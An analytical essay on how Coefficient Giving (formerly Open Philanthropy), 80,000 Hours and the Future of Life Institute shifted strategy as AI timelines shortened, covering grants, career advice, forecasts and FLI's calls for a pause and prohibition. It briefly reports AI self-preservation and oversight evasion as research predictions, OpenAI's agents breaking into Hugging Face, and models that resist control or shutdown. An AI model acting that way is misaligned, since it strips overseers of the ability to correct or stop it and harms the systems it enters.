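In spring 2023, Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance and policy program, published 12 tentative ideas for US policy that he thought could reduce existential risk from AI. They included licenses for companies that develop the most advanced models, government tracking of advanced chips, mandatory testing, and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. He also suggested a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety.

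Most of these ideas rest on the belief that companies won't restrain themselves enough unless they are forced to. The antitrust exemption depends on a little more goodwill, since it would achieve nothing if companies didn't want to cooperate. Both beliefs can be true if the problem is mainly competition. Tuna made roughly this point to Forbes India, saying that there is immense competitive pressure to develop AI as quickly as possible and that managing the risks needs coordination across companies and countries. She compared AI to nuclear energy in the United States, where she thinks more thoughtful early regulation could have prevented the accidents that led to much harsher rules.

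Open Philanthropy also had less direct ways of influencing policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that it was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the article objected that a billionaire was paying for people to work close to lawmakers while Congress was deciding what to do about AI. They feared the fellows would direct attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also argued that strict licensing could protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy, from competitors.

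In his review of 2023, published the following March, Berger replied to the general charge of undue influence. He welcomed hard questions about the incentives of everyone in the debate, including Open Philanthropy, and said he wanted more funders to get involved. He also said that Open Philanthropy's grantees and staff disagreed deeply about how likely catastrophes are, what form they might take and how to prevent them. As an example, he cited one group of researchers who had found that language models could help people with little training develop pathogens, and a paper from the research organization RAND that found no added risk from current models.

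This is a fair answer to the claim that the grantees all repeat one opinion. It doesn't really answer the complaint about the fellows, which was that a private donor was helping decide who advises Congress and which questions those advisers consider important. Two researchers can disagree about whether AI makes bioweapons easier to build while both spend their time on bioweapons. Berger didn't deny having influence. He agreed with the critics on much of what happened but disagreed about whether it was good. In the same review, he wrote that without Open Philanthropy's efforts, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and policymakers would have been slower to act.

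Training fellows changes policy more slowly than lobbying for a bill. It makes most sense for a funder who expects many decisions about AI over several years and doesn't yet know which will matter.

The policy program kept growing after the dispute. In 2024 it issued its first request for proposals, in six subject areas. A later request, with a January 2026 deadline, covered topics including technical governance, law, international coordination and strategy. Grants typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, from the think tank Institute for Progress, as its first managing director of public policy.

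### The turn to technical research

Berger found 2024 disappointing for policy. Governments were less interested in AI safety than in 2023, and he hadn't predicted how strongly opponents of regulation would organize. He was much happier with technical research. Researchers had long predicted that advanced AI might try to preserve itself or exploit gaps in human oversight, and models had become capable enough for researchers to test some of these predictions. He called the early evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

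Open Philanthropy had been spending little on technical safety work. About $25 million, roughly half of its technical safety grants in 2024, went to benchmarks for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own). The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic used these benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. Berger thought total technical safety spending was too low and wrote that they were "now playing catchup". He said the delay was partly due to trouble hiring qualified senior people, and that a search for an outsider to lead the program had failed. He also said Open Philanthropy had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants and had been slow to notice that progress in AI was making such research more useful.

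The second reason has nothing to do with timelines. Someone could have expected AGI in 2030 all along and still have thought that nobody knew what experiments to run. When the models improved, that person would have had good reason to spend more without changing their forecast. Coefficient Giving describes early 2025 in similar terms, saying that money and talent had replaced useful lines of research as the main constraint on progress.

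Peter Favaloro took over the technical program from Cotra in late 2024. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals that described the research directions it thought most promising and offered at least $40 million over a few months, possibly much more. It also changed its approval process for these grants so that the team could move faster. The request was a major reason technical giving rose to $157 million that year, in grants averaging less than $800,000. Berger's letter doesn't specify how much of that total came through the request.

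Technical grants require some trust in AI companies, or at least in someone's power over them. A researcher may discover that a model is deceptive, or work out how to prevent deception, but this helps only if the company changes what it does. Open Philanthropy's grants for information security, another area where Berger thought it had been slow to hire, also require some trust. They pay for work to prevent the theft of the numerical values that make up a trained model. To fund this work, a funder has to believe that the company is a safer owner of its models than whoever might steal them, though not necessarily that the company is safe.

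Berger also asked whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because timelines seemed to have shortened. He left the question open in March 2025, saying much depended on whether Open Philanthropy could find enough good grants quickly.

Open Philanthropy's best-known forecasters, Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, had done the most to develop its views on AI. All three left in 2025, the year of its largest increase in AI giving up to then, so a new report from them is unlikely to have caused the increase. Berger wrote that he was very sad to lose them but glad that there were now other places for such work, mentioning the research organizations Forethought and METR. He felt a growing need for researchers who could turn big-picture ideas into plans for grants, and said that rebuilding an AI research team might be a priority for 2026.

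### Larger grants and new organizations

By March 2026, Berger was more worried that time was short. He wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had, and that he was coming to expect fast progress to continue by default. Coefficient Giving's leaders had been paying more attention to short timelines in recent months, though he stressed that the organization had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was supporting a range of approaches. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page for Coefficient Giving's AI fund, says there is a "strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains.

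Even so, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. His grantmakers could give more to organizations they already funded or spend their time helping to start new ones. Helping to start new ones takes much more work per dollar at first but might allow far more spending in 2027 and 2028. If he had to choose, he preferred the later growth.

The program's staff expected a much larger figure for 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post, forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, plus more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient Giving advises. People trying to attract applicants have a reason to mention large numbers. With about 70 people on AI safety, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates, $1 billion would come to about $14 million per person. Four years after Cotra described the problem, the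 staff were again short of grantmakers, and had closed a request for proposals because they could not run it alongside their other work. Even $1 billion in AI grants would not necessarily be most of Coefficient Giving's total, because in 2026 it also raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion.

The 2026 grants include $36 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organizations to investigate, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Funding this kind of investigator assumes that a company's own account of such an incident isn't enough, and that the company will let outsiders in, since Redwood could hardly have done the work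 without OpenAI's cooperation.

Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' value, as more of its funding comes from people who got rich on AI. In the Redwood case, Tuna and Moskovitz own no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India. Their stake in its competitor Anthropic, now in a nonprofit vehicle, was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. This arrangement removes any personal profit, but a conflict remains because the nonprofit would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

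Coefficient Giving also committed $160 million to another grantee, Resolution, slightly more than the technical program gave in all of 2025. About a third of the money, $52 million, is conditional, so Coefficient Giving can plan for a much larger organization and still hold some money back if things go badly. A funder certain that the next year would decide everything would have less reason to make part of a grant conditional.

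Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, on the premise that the world isn't ready for transformative AI and that there are critical, unsolved problems "that no one owns". Berger had pointed out in his March letter that some of the organization's best grants required staff to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund. He also described how a $250,000 grant in 2019 helped some Stanford students start what became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to around 100 at a time, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

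A new organization in late 2026 may not have the several years that MATS had to grow. Project Tailwind makes sense if founders can get useful work done much faster than MATS did, or if AI takes longer to arrive than Berger now fears. Both may be true, and a funder that diversifies its grants doesn't have to decide between them.

### Zabel's advice for short timelines

Claire Zabel, one of the managing directors of the AI fund, leads Coefficient Giving's preparations for the possibility that little time is left. In late 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, shared some of Zabel's advice with listeners in *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*. According to Rodriguez, Zabel thinks most people should be influencing AI companies as employees or from outside, influencing policy that can move very fast, or doing safety research that can produce useful results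 quickly. She also thinks that how people at leading AI companies use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there.

Each of these prioritizes speed, and the advice leaves out much of what Open Philanthropy used to fund, such as long academic training. The advice also suggests limited trust in AI companies. Rodriguez mentions groups such as the Midas Project and Nightingale, which tell the public what these companies are doing. Public pressure is worth applying only if companies would behave worse without it and care enough about their reputations to respond.

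Zabel also argues that people should switch jobs right away. If only a year remains in which anyone can make a difference, and it takes three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed, then someone who starts now has nine useful months. Someone who waits a month has eight, and so loses about 11% of the good they could have done.

If there are *T* months left and switching takes *s* months, a delay of *d* months removes a fraction *d*/(*T* − *s*) of the useful time. This fraction depends heavily on *T*. If switching takes three months, a one-month delay removes 1/21 of the useful time (about 5%) with two years left and 1/117 (less than 1%) with ten years left. Someone who needs six months to switch and has only one year left would lose a sixth. The formula counts all months equally, although someone new to a job may do little good at first, and a month before an important vote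 could matter as much as many ordinary months.

Most people aren't certain how much time is left. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of one year and an 80% chance of ten can expect about 95 useful months (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 117), and a month's delay loses only about 1% of that. The loss gets closer to 11% if a month of work does far more good in the one-year case, for example because so few people are ready for it. Zabel's job is to prepare for that case, so it is natural for her to assume it in her calculation. A listener deciding whether to leave a job in global health has to consider both cases, and how much good they would give up by leaving.

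Rodriguez thinks there might be only a year left, and she asked listeners to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She disclosed that Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she was recommending.

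## Why 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI

Rodriguez made her appeal 20 months after 80,000 Hours committed most of its effort to AI. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced that decision on the EA Forum on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The organization would direct new work toward helping people make the arrival of AGI go safely, and would keep its older material on other problems online. He acknowledged that this was a bet and might fail.

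### What changed and what stayed

The decision affected articles most. 80,000 Hours told readers not to expect new articles, for the foreseeable future, on topics unrelated to making AGI go well. It had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety properly, and every article on another topic took time away from that work. But it defined relevance fairly broadly. Staff would ask how much a piece of work helped AI go better, so an article on pandemics could qualify if AI made them more likely.

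The podcast had to change more, since only about 12 of its 38 episodes in 2024 had focused on AI. Rodriguez told a worried listener that she expected about 80% of episodes to focus on AI over the next two years. If the podcast kept releasing 38 episodes a year, that would cut those on other subjects from about 26 to about eight. She said she had loved covering subjects such as invertebrate welfare and was very sad to be doing less of it.

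Listing a job in another field takes little time away from finding jobs in AI, so the job board kept listing both. Its staff would spend less time looking for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and would rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell. Jobs in biosecurity and nuclear security still counted as relevant to AGI. The advisers became choosier about applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. They also began approaching people who might be able to contribute to AI safety soon, according to 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025.

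80,000 Hours still went ahead with a general career guide for Penguin Random House. The text was nearly ready, and staff thought it would get more people thinking about the impact of their careers, which would help with AI too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the guide was due out in late May 2026 with two new chapters on AI's effects on the job market and why AI was the most pressing issue facing society.

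### The reasons for the decision

The first reason Bowerman gave was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, though far from guaranteed. He wrote that five years earlier, most of the staff would have predicted a much later date. He cited forecasts submitted to the website Metaculus, Epoch AI's research on how long developers could keep scaling up their models, the views of people inside the leading AI companies, and a review of the arguments by the research group Convergence Analysis.

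One reader objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast. A system could meet its definition of AGI by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. It wouldn't have to work at a task for weeks or learn a new job as quickly as a person does. A staff member agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said they had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, staff mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind. The staff member also thought AI might become strategically important before it met that definition, for example by automating AI research. Cotra had shortened her timelines in 2022 for much the same reason.

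The second reason was that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms settled. This reason depends less on when AGI arrives. A law passed in 2026 could govern AI for decades even if AGI didn't come until 2040, and anyone who wanted to shape that law would need to be in a position to do so before it passed.

Finally, 80,000 Hours thought it could help more people use that opportunity. It already had a large audience, advisers who talked to people individually, and contacts at organizations that were hiring.

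80,000 Hours had long ranked AI first among the world's problems. By its own account, it decided to concentrate on AGI because AGI might arrive sooner than it had expected, so it would lose more by spending time on anything else. Bowerman did not argue that AI had turned out to be more dangerous than 80,000 Hours had thought, and in 2025 the organization took the size of the risk more or less as given. One critic on the forum noticed this, writing that timelines had shortened but that it wasn't obvious whether the case for an existential risk had become stronger or weaker.

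### Changes before the announcement

80,000 Hours had begun to act on shorter timelines about two years earlier. From 2018 to January 2021 it ran a service that gave employers lists of promising candidates. It paused the service because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and because a small staff was running too many programs. It restarted the service in 2023, explaining that it now knew about more people's careers and that the number of important jobs to fill had grown, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. Staff had also come to think that transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon. This made programs with quick results, such as candidate lists that can fill a job within months, more attractive relative to articles on choosing a degree, which may take ten years to do any good.

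By mid-2025 the service had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. By then, language models had cut the staff time for each search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes.

Staff may have changed their minds well before they could change the strategy. Brenton Mayer ran 80,000 Hours during the leave Lempel took after FTX collapsed. In October 2023 Lempel decided not to come back, and Bowerman took over in January 2024. According to the review, the long interim had made ambitious plans difficult, and the organization became stable enough to work out a strategy only under Bowerman.

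Chana Messinger, who joined in early 2025 to run the new video program and took no part in the decision, told critics on the forum that 80,000 Hours had been discussing it for more than a year. If so, the discussion began before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that made short timelines popular. Those models would not have prompted the discussion, though they may have decided its outcome.

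80,000 Hours wrote the review after the announcement and warned that it was more positive than a longer review would have been. People explaining a decision afterward also tend to find early signs of it. Still, the candidate searches restarted in 2023, which was a fairly natural choice for an organization that expected to have less time.

Between 2022 and 2024, 80,000 Hours grew its staff by about half, to 37, and its annual costs rose from $6.7 million to $10.4 million. It reported reaching 50 staff in its update on the second half of 2025. With this growth, it could have added AI work without dropping much else. It still raised the bar for other topics, which shows how strongly it preferred to use even its new capacity for AI.

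### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

The 2025 announcement included no probability for AGI. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" on its website to "AGI within the next decade." It explained in a note that it still considered AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. It gave neither period a probability above 50%.

The note implies that 80,000 Hours considers AGI less likely to arrive by 2030 than between 2030 and 2035, and gives the later period a probability of at most 50%. This leaves some probability that AGI arrives after 2035 or never. The note is otherwise consistent with very different forecasts. An organization could have written it while giving the two periods 10% and 15%, for a 25% chance of AGI by 2035, or 40% and 45%, for an 85% chance. If 80,000 Hours thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not, it must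 give the later period more than 25%, because that is the larger of two probabilities that add up to more than 50%. Whether it thinks so is unclear from the note, and people use "plausible" for probabilities of both 10% and 40%.

It's also hard to tell how much 80,000 Hours had changed its mind. Suppose that in early 2025 it put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, including 5% for 2025 itself, and the chance of AGI in the following five years at 28%. When 2025 ended without AGI, it would have had to drop the 5% and scale up the other probabilities, to 25/95 (about 26%) for the rest of the first period and 28/95 (about 29%) for the second. The second period would then be more likely just because a year had passed without AGI. A much larger change of mind would fit the note equally well.

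### Why forecasts moved in 2025

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on 29 January, Rob Wiblin (2026) tried to explain why AGI timelines had become much shorter early in 2025 and then longer again.

The excitement started with reasoning models, which developers train on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, and allow to work on a question for a while before answering. Many people hoped these skills would carry over to messier tasks. By late 2025 the models were much better at mathematics and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event.

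Wiblin also thought that more than two-thirds of the improvement had come from giving models longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Developers could afford to go from no thinking time to one minute, but the world didn't have enough chips for ten or 100 minutes in ordinary use. More training was expensive too, because a model might write hundreds of pages on a problem and then learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, per unit of computation, this method might be only a millionth as efficient as the older method of training models to predict the next word.

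Older doubts also got more attention. Models didn't improve on the job as a new employee does. Automating software engineering would leave much of AI research unautomated, and further improvements might become harder to find as researchers used up the easy ones. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, had left that last factor out of its model. Including it lengthened its timelines by one to two years.

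Over the year, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin said he would be shocked if AI research were fully automated in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. He wasn't very confident in his explanation, because AI companies had hit diminishing returns several times before and had always found something else to scale up.

He also argued that AI has grown quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy. By about 2032 there wouldn't be much left to take, which makes the early 2030s important, because progress would probably slow if AGI hadn't arrived by then. Cotra had reasoned similarly in 2022 about spending on computation. This would help explain why someone might give a large probability to AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035 and still leave a lot for later, though 80,000 Hours didn't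 say that its own estimate rested on this argument.

Wiblin did not conclude from this that AI was less urgent. He pointed out that well-known skeptics, who used to say human-level AI was decades away, now said about ten years, which he thought was still a short time to prepare. Anyone who agrees can accept the later forecasts and keep the strategy. But the choice of which careers to recommend does depend on the timing, because a five-year doctorate is a reasonable plan if AGI arrives in 2036 and a poor one if it arrives in 2029.

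Six months later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin called the January episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Programmers had discovered over the winter that AI agents could finish substantial projects on their own. He also took back part of his argument about thinking time. Redwood Research had found that having an AI complete a task still cost about 3% as much as paying a person, even as the tasks got longer. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them more to do.

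Wiblin's timelines had shortened by about a year since January. He still considered the mid-2030s a real possibility, partly because AI remained bad at messy jobs such as running a café. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours still used the phrase "within the next decade" on its website.

### The appeal of November 2026

80,000 Hours (2026) published Rodriguez's appeal in its newsletter on 30 November, with the line "Spend 2027 working on AI safety". Rodriguez had previously said something like "maybe" when people working to save children's lives or reduce animal suffering asked her whether to switch to AI. She now saw little doubt about what was most important, and she asked them to switch.

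Rodriguez believed AI companies were close to handing over their research to their own models. If progress then sped up, she said, the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, meaning that companies could have models that were smarter than people in every way, didn't do what people wanted, and couldn't be controlled or switched off. She cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as evidence that careful people were changing their minds. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months.

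Much of the appeal was personal. Rodriguez said she would rather spend the next year working normal hours and thinking about a second child, but couldn't live with herself if it turned out to be the last year that mattered and she hadn't given it everything. She presented the idea that there might be only a year left as her own belief.

80,000 Hours produced the episode, and Rodriguez sent people to its automated career adviser, so her view was more than a private opinion. But she asked for more than the organization had. Its 2025 announcement said that not everyone trying to do as much good as possible with their career should work on AI, and that sentence was still on the website in August 2026. Rodriguez wanted everyone who could help to do so, including people already working on other important problems. She said they could go back to that work if the world got through this.

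Todd, the co-founder, had given more cautious advice in May, when he told podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) that not everyone needed to bet on the shortest timeline. His scenarios ranged from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he thought the right choice depended partly on a person's career stage. A senior government official can do a lot in 2027, while a recent graduate may have much more influence later.

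These statements are hard to compare because they concern different events.

| Date | Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 80,000 Hours | AGI | Plausible by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Wiblin | Full automation of AI research | Imaginable in 2028, plausible by 2029 or 2030 |
| Early 2026 | 80,000 Hours | AGI | More likely in 2030–2035 than by 2030; neither above 50% |
| July 2026 | Wiblin | Full automation of AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
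| November 2026 | Rodriguez | Point of no return | Possible within 12–18 months |

Rodriguez's estimate is consistent with the organization's, because she said only that the point of no return could come that soon, which someone who gave it a 15% chance could also have said. She also judged this chance high enough for people to leave other work immediately. The newsletter had covered the same subject for some time, though not always with the same urgency. All 12 posts it listed from 24 September to 30 November concerned AI, including a plan for the new Congress and advice to employees of AI companies on how to delay AI that improves itself.

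### Objections and replies

In the 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than for any other source. Many who objected to the 2025 announcement wanted 80,000 Hours to remain a way into effective altruism for people who didn't yet have a view about AI.

An organizer at the University of Chicago wrote that his group had always asked people finishing its introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for advice, but would probably now stop. The man who had managed the French translation of the career guide said he would have skipped a website about AI careers when he first looked for advice. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and he gave the largest share of his previous year's donations to AI. This is only one case, but it suggests that a broad website can also be good at recruiting for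 AI safety.

Another critic suggested keeping 80,000 Hours as it was and starting a separate organization for AI. 80,000 Hours replied that staff had considered a separate website and didn't rule it out, but the main question was what to do with the staff, website and connections it already had. A new site would take time to build an audience. Staff also felt that the existing site misrepresented their views by conveying so little urgency. Some readers thought the new approach was at least more honest than appearing open to every cause while steering people toward AI.

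One commenter argued that 80,000 Hours should stay neutral because effective altruism should have at least one organization that gives career advice across all causes, and 80,000 Hours was the best one to do it. Another replied that the same argument works for AI, since there should be an organization that gives excellent advice on AI careers right now, and perhaps only 80,000 Hours could do that quickly. These arguments leave open which gap another group could fill sooner. Probably Good already gave general career advice, and Animal Advocacy Careers covered work on animals, though both were much smaller. The case for 80,000 Hours to do the AI work itself is stronger if less time is available.

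Messinger agreed that fewer people would discover effective altruism and called this a definite loss, but one worth accepting. Bowerman said his organization existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems and that recruiting for the movement had never been its purpose. Critics replied that it recruited for the movement regardless of its purpose, and that the announcement should have discussed the loss.

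The total audience didn't shrink. By mid-2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' material as in all of 2024, mostly because of videos. A film about *AI 2027* got nearly two million views in its first week. But staff suspected that people who found the podcast on YouTube might be less engaged than other listeners, and viewing hours don't measure how many people who would otherwise have gone into global health or biosecurity didn't.

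Other readers worried that if AI leveled off at an impressive but manageable stage, people might distrust 80,000 Hours' advice for years. A staff member conceded that this could happen, and said it would probably be worse for the organization's impact but better for the world. 80,000 Hours planned to tell readers how uncertain it was and to warn them that a career plan that depends on fast progress may not work out. One reader pointed out that its reputation would improve if it turned out to be right. The note explaining the 2026 edit is a small sign that 80,000 Hours will admit when its forecasts change, though that would be little comfort to someone who had given up another career because of the earlier forecast.

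A more philosophical objection was that existential risk outranks global health or animal welfare only for people who give great weight to future generations, perhaps so much that tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide everything. A commenter answered that each year of campaigning for a pause might give humanity an extra year, at a cost of a few billion dollars. With about eight billion people alive, that is roughly a dollar per year of life. This estimate holds only if everyone would otherwise die and the campaigning works, and people disagree about both. 80,000 Hours staff said that the risks were high enough to come first without extreme assumptions, though people might need to care somewhat about future generations to agree.

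The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that 80,000 Hours hadn't gone far enough. He wrote that helping AGI "go well" assumes that it can, and he saw no credible way it could. He thought that encouraging talented people to join AI companies had made those companies look responsible and done nothing to slow them down. 80,000 Hours replied that its staff were less pessimistic, and doubted that anyone could stop the whole world from developing such a profitable technology. By July 2026 Wiblin, who had declined to sign an open letter for a pause in 2023, thought that the benefits of slowing down were about to outweigh the drawbacks.

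Some people mainly disliked how they learned of the decision. Readers complained that they had received no warning or chance to comment, and that the announcement barely acknowledged people working on other causes. Defenders said that 80,000 Hours was an independent organization with no duty to hold a vote. That's true, but a few months' notice would have let student groups and Probably Good prepare. Messinger said the discussion had lasted over a year, which suggests that the decision wasn't hasty, but also that there was time to warn people. Staff said they wished they had shown more awareness of the decision's downsides.

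Another reader asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to a broader focus under specific conditions, such as investment in AI falling below a stated amount or models failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had partly met this request in its announcement, where it set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong.

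The absence of AGI in 2030 wouldn't be enough of a sign, because 80,000 Hours already puts the probability of AGI by then below 50%. Investment and benchmark scores would be more useful, since they could show progress slowing years before any forecast date.

80,000 Hours listed no such signs in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, which deliberately left out future plans. In August 2026, the announcement page also had none and still described identifying them as something staff planned to do. 80,000 Hours published a new strategy statement in May 2026, according to PulseAugur's *80,000 Hours prioritizes AI safety careers to tackle existential risks*. That statement would be a natural place for the list, so 80,000 Hours may have published it there.

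## The Future of Life Institute's move into campaigning

FLI had worked on AI since 2014 and mainly changed its methods, whereas 80,000 Hours kept most of its methods and narrowed its subject. In its early years, FLI brought researchers together and funded their projects. By 2026 it was running television advertisements and calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor, has publicly objected to the change. FLI campaigns far more than it used to, but its accounts don't show that it stopped making grants.

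### Research grants and the Buterin gift

FLI's first open letter on AI, which followed its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Prominent machine learning researchers signed the letter, which didn't ask them to stop any of their work. Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants, and in the first round FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, its staff helped assess the applications and thought more of them were strong than they had expected.

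FLI remained small for years afterward. Tax filings on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer show that it received about $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 through 2020, including less than $500,000 in 2020. In 2021 it received $670.5 million, about 50 times as much as in all its previous years combined.

Nearly all of it came from Buterin, who had never wanted the money. The creator of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of all the coins without asking, so it could benefit from his name. In spring 2021 the price soared. The forum post *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* puts his holdings of such coins at about $13 billion at their peak. Buterin expected a crash and hurried to get rid of them. He sold what he could, gave $50 million to GiveWell, and split the remaining Shiba Inu coins between FLI and a Covid relief fund in India.

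Most of the value of a holding like this can't be turned into cash, because selling a large number of coins lowers the price of the rest. Fortune (2021) reported that the price fell by 33% after Buterin gave about a tenth of the available coins to the relief fund. He therefore expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for its half. In CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* (2026), he says FLI got roughly $500 million.

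FLI's figures are consistent with that. It recorded the coins at their value when it received them, then lost $123.6 million selling assets in 2021, which left about $547 million of the year's contributions. Its *2023 financial statement* shows a further $151 million loss on investments in 2022, which left a little under $400 million before any spending.

The gift paid for the $25 million grant program that FLI opened in 2021. FLI also used it to start fellowships in Buterin's name, which cover tuition, living costs and research expenses for doctoral students working on technical AI safety. FLI supports postdoctoral researchers in the field as well. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) described work on extreme risks as badly under-resourced, with "tremendous opportunity for grantmaking", and gave no sign that FLI would soon lose interest in grants.

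### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't do so quickly. The letter received more than 33,000 signatures, according to Longterm Wiki, but the leading companies did not pause.

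FLI proposed that the labs and outside experts use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules. This assumed they could agree fairly quickly, and that the rules would make the next systems safe enough to train. FLI also assumed a few companies could stop the race by themselves, which was reasonable when hardly anyone else could train a model larger than GPT-4.

The letter's argument depended much less on AI timelines. It raised the possibility that machines might replace people altogether, but it also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could sign it for those reasons alone.

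The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, and executive director, Anthony Aguirre, were encouraged by 2023 as a whole. In the institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025), they saw their sense of urgency reflected in stronger European rules, hearings in Congress and the first international summit on AI safety.

For the next year and a half, FLI mostly asked for conventional legislation. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organization, in a letter proposing three US policies, including licensing for AI. In 2024 it published guides to the European Union's new AI Act, campaigned against deepfakes, and convened a panel of experts to grade six AI companies on safety. In the United States, it worked mainly to support SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models.

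California's governor vetoed SB 1047, although it had support from both parties, AI experts, labor unions and well-known entertainers. FLI saw the episode as a setback but also as evidence of growing demand for regulation, and it predicted that similar bills would eventually succeed. Losing despite expert support gave FLI some reason to seek the support of more voters.

### From a pause to a prohibition

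Aguirre published his essay *Keep the Future Human* in early 2025. FLI introduced it by claiming that humanity was "on the brink" of AGI and that it was time to "close the gates" on both AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre defined AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thought people could get most of what they wanted from systems that lacked at least one of the three, and that such systems would be much easier to control.

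His plan had four steps. Governments would track the computing power used for AI, and set a legal limit on how much anyone may use to train or run a single system. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for the harm they cause, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Safety requirements would become stricter as systems became more capable. The limit on computing power is the step that would close the gates, and it depends on large computing facilities being few and conspicuous enough for governments to find.

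In October 2025 FLI released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, counted over 50,000 signatories soon afterward, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. By the autumn of 2026, FLI's *Artificial Intelligence* page showed 134,015 signatures.

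Replacing "pause" with "prohibition" puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Under the 2023 letter, companies could have resumed development after six months unless someone found a reason to extend the pause. Under the Statement, nobody could build superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied, however long that took. The earlier letter did say that labs should develop powerful AI only once people were confident that its effects would be positive, but it didn't make that confidence a condition for ending the pause.

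The Statement is also narrower than the letter. The letter's pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI's next large model. The Statement's prohibition applies to superintelligence, which nobody had built in 2025, and would let companies keep training bigger models as long as they weren't developing superintelligence. The Statement is narrower than Aguirre's essay too, since he wanted to stop AGI as well. FLI had a good reason to ask for less, because religious leaders and computer scientists who disagree about chatbots can still both oppose superintelligence.

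The Statement assumes that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely but that somebody might learn. Setting conditions for lifting the ban would make no sense if superintelligence could never be safe, and the ban would be unnecessary if companies could be expected to solve the problem along the way. FLI argues that the danger comes from intelligence itself. People can overpower other animals without relying on any particular weapon, and a chess program can beat a human player without relying on any particular move. If that is right, blocking each dangerous use separately won't be enough.

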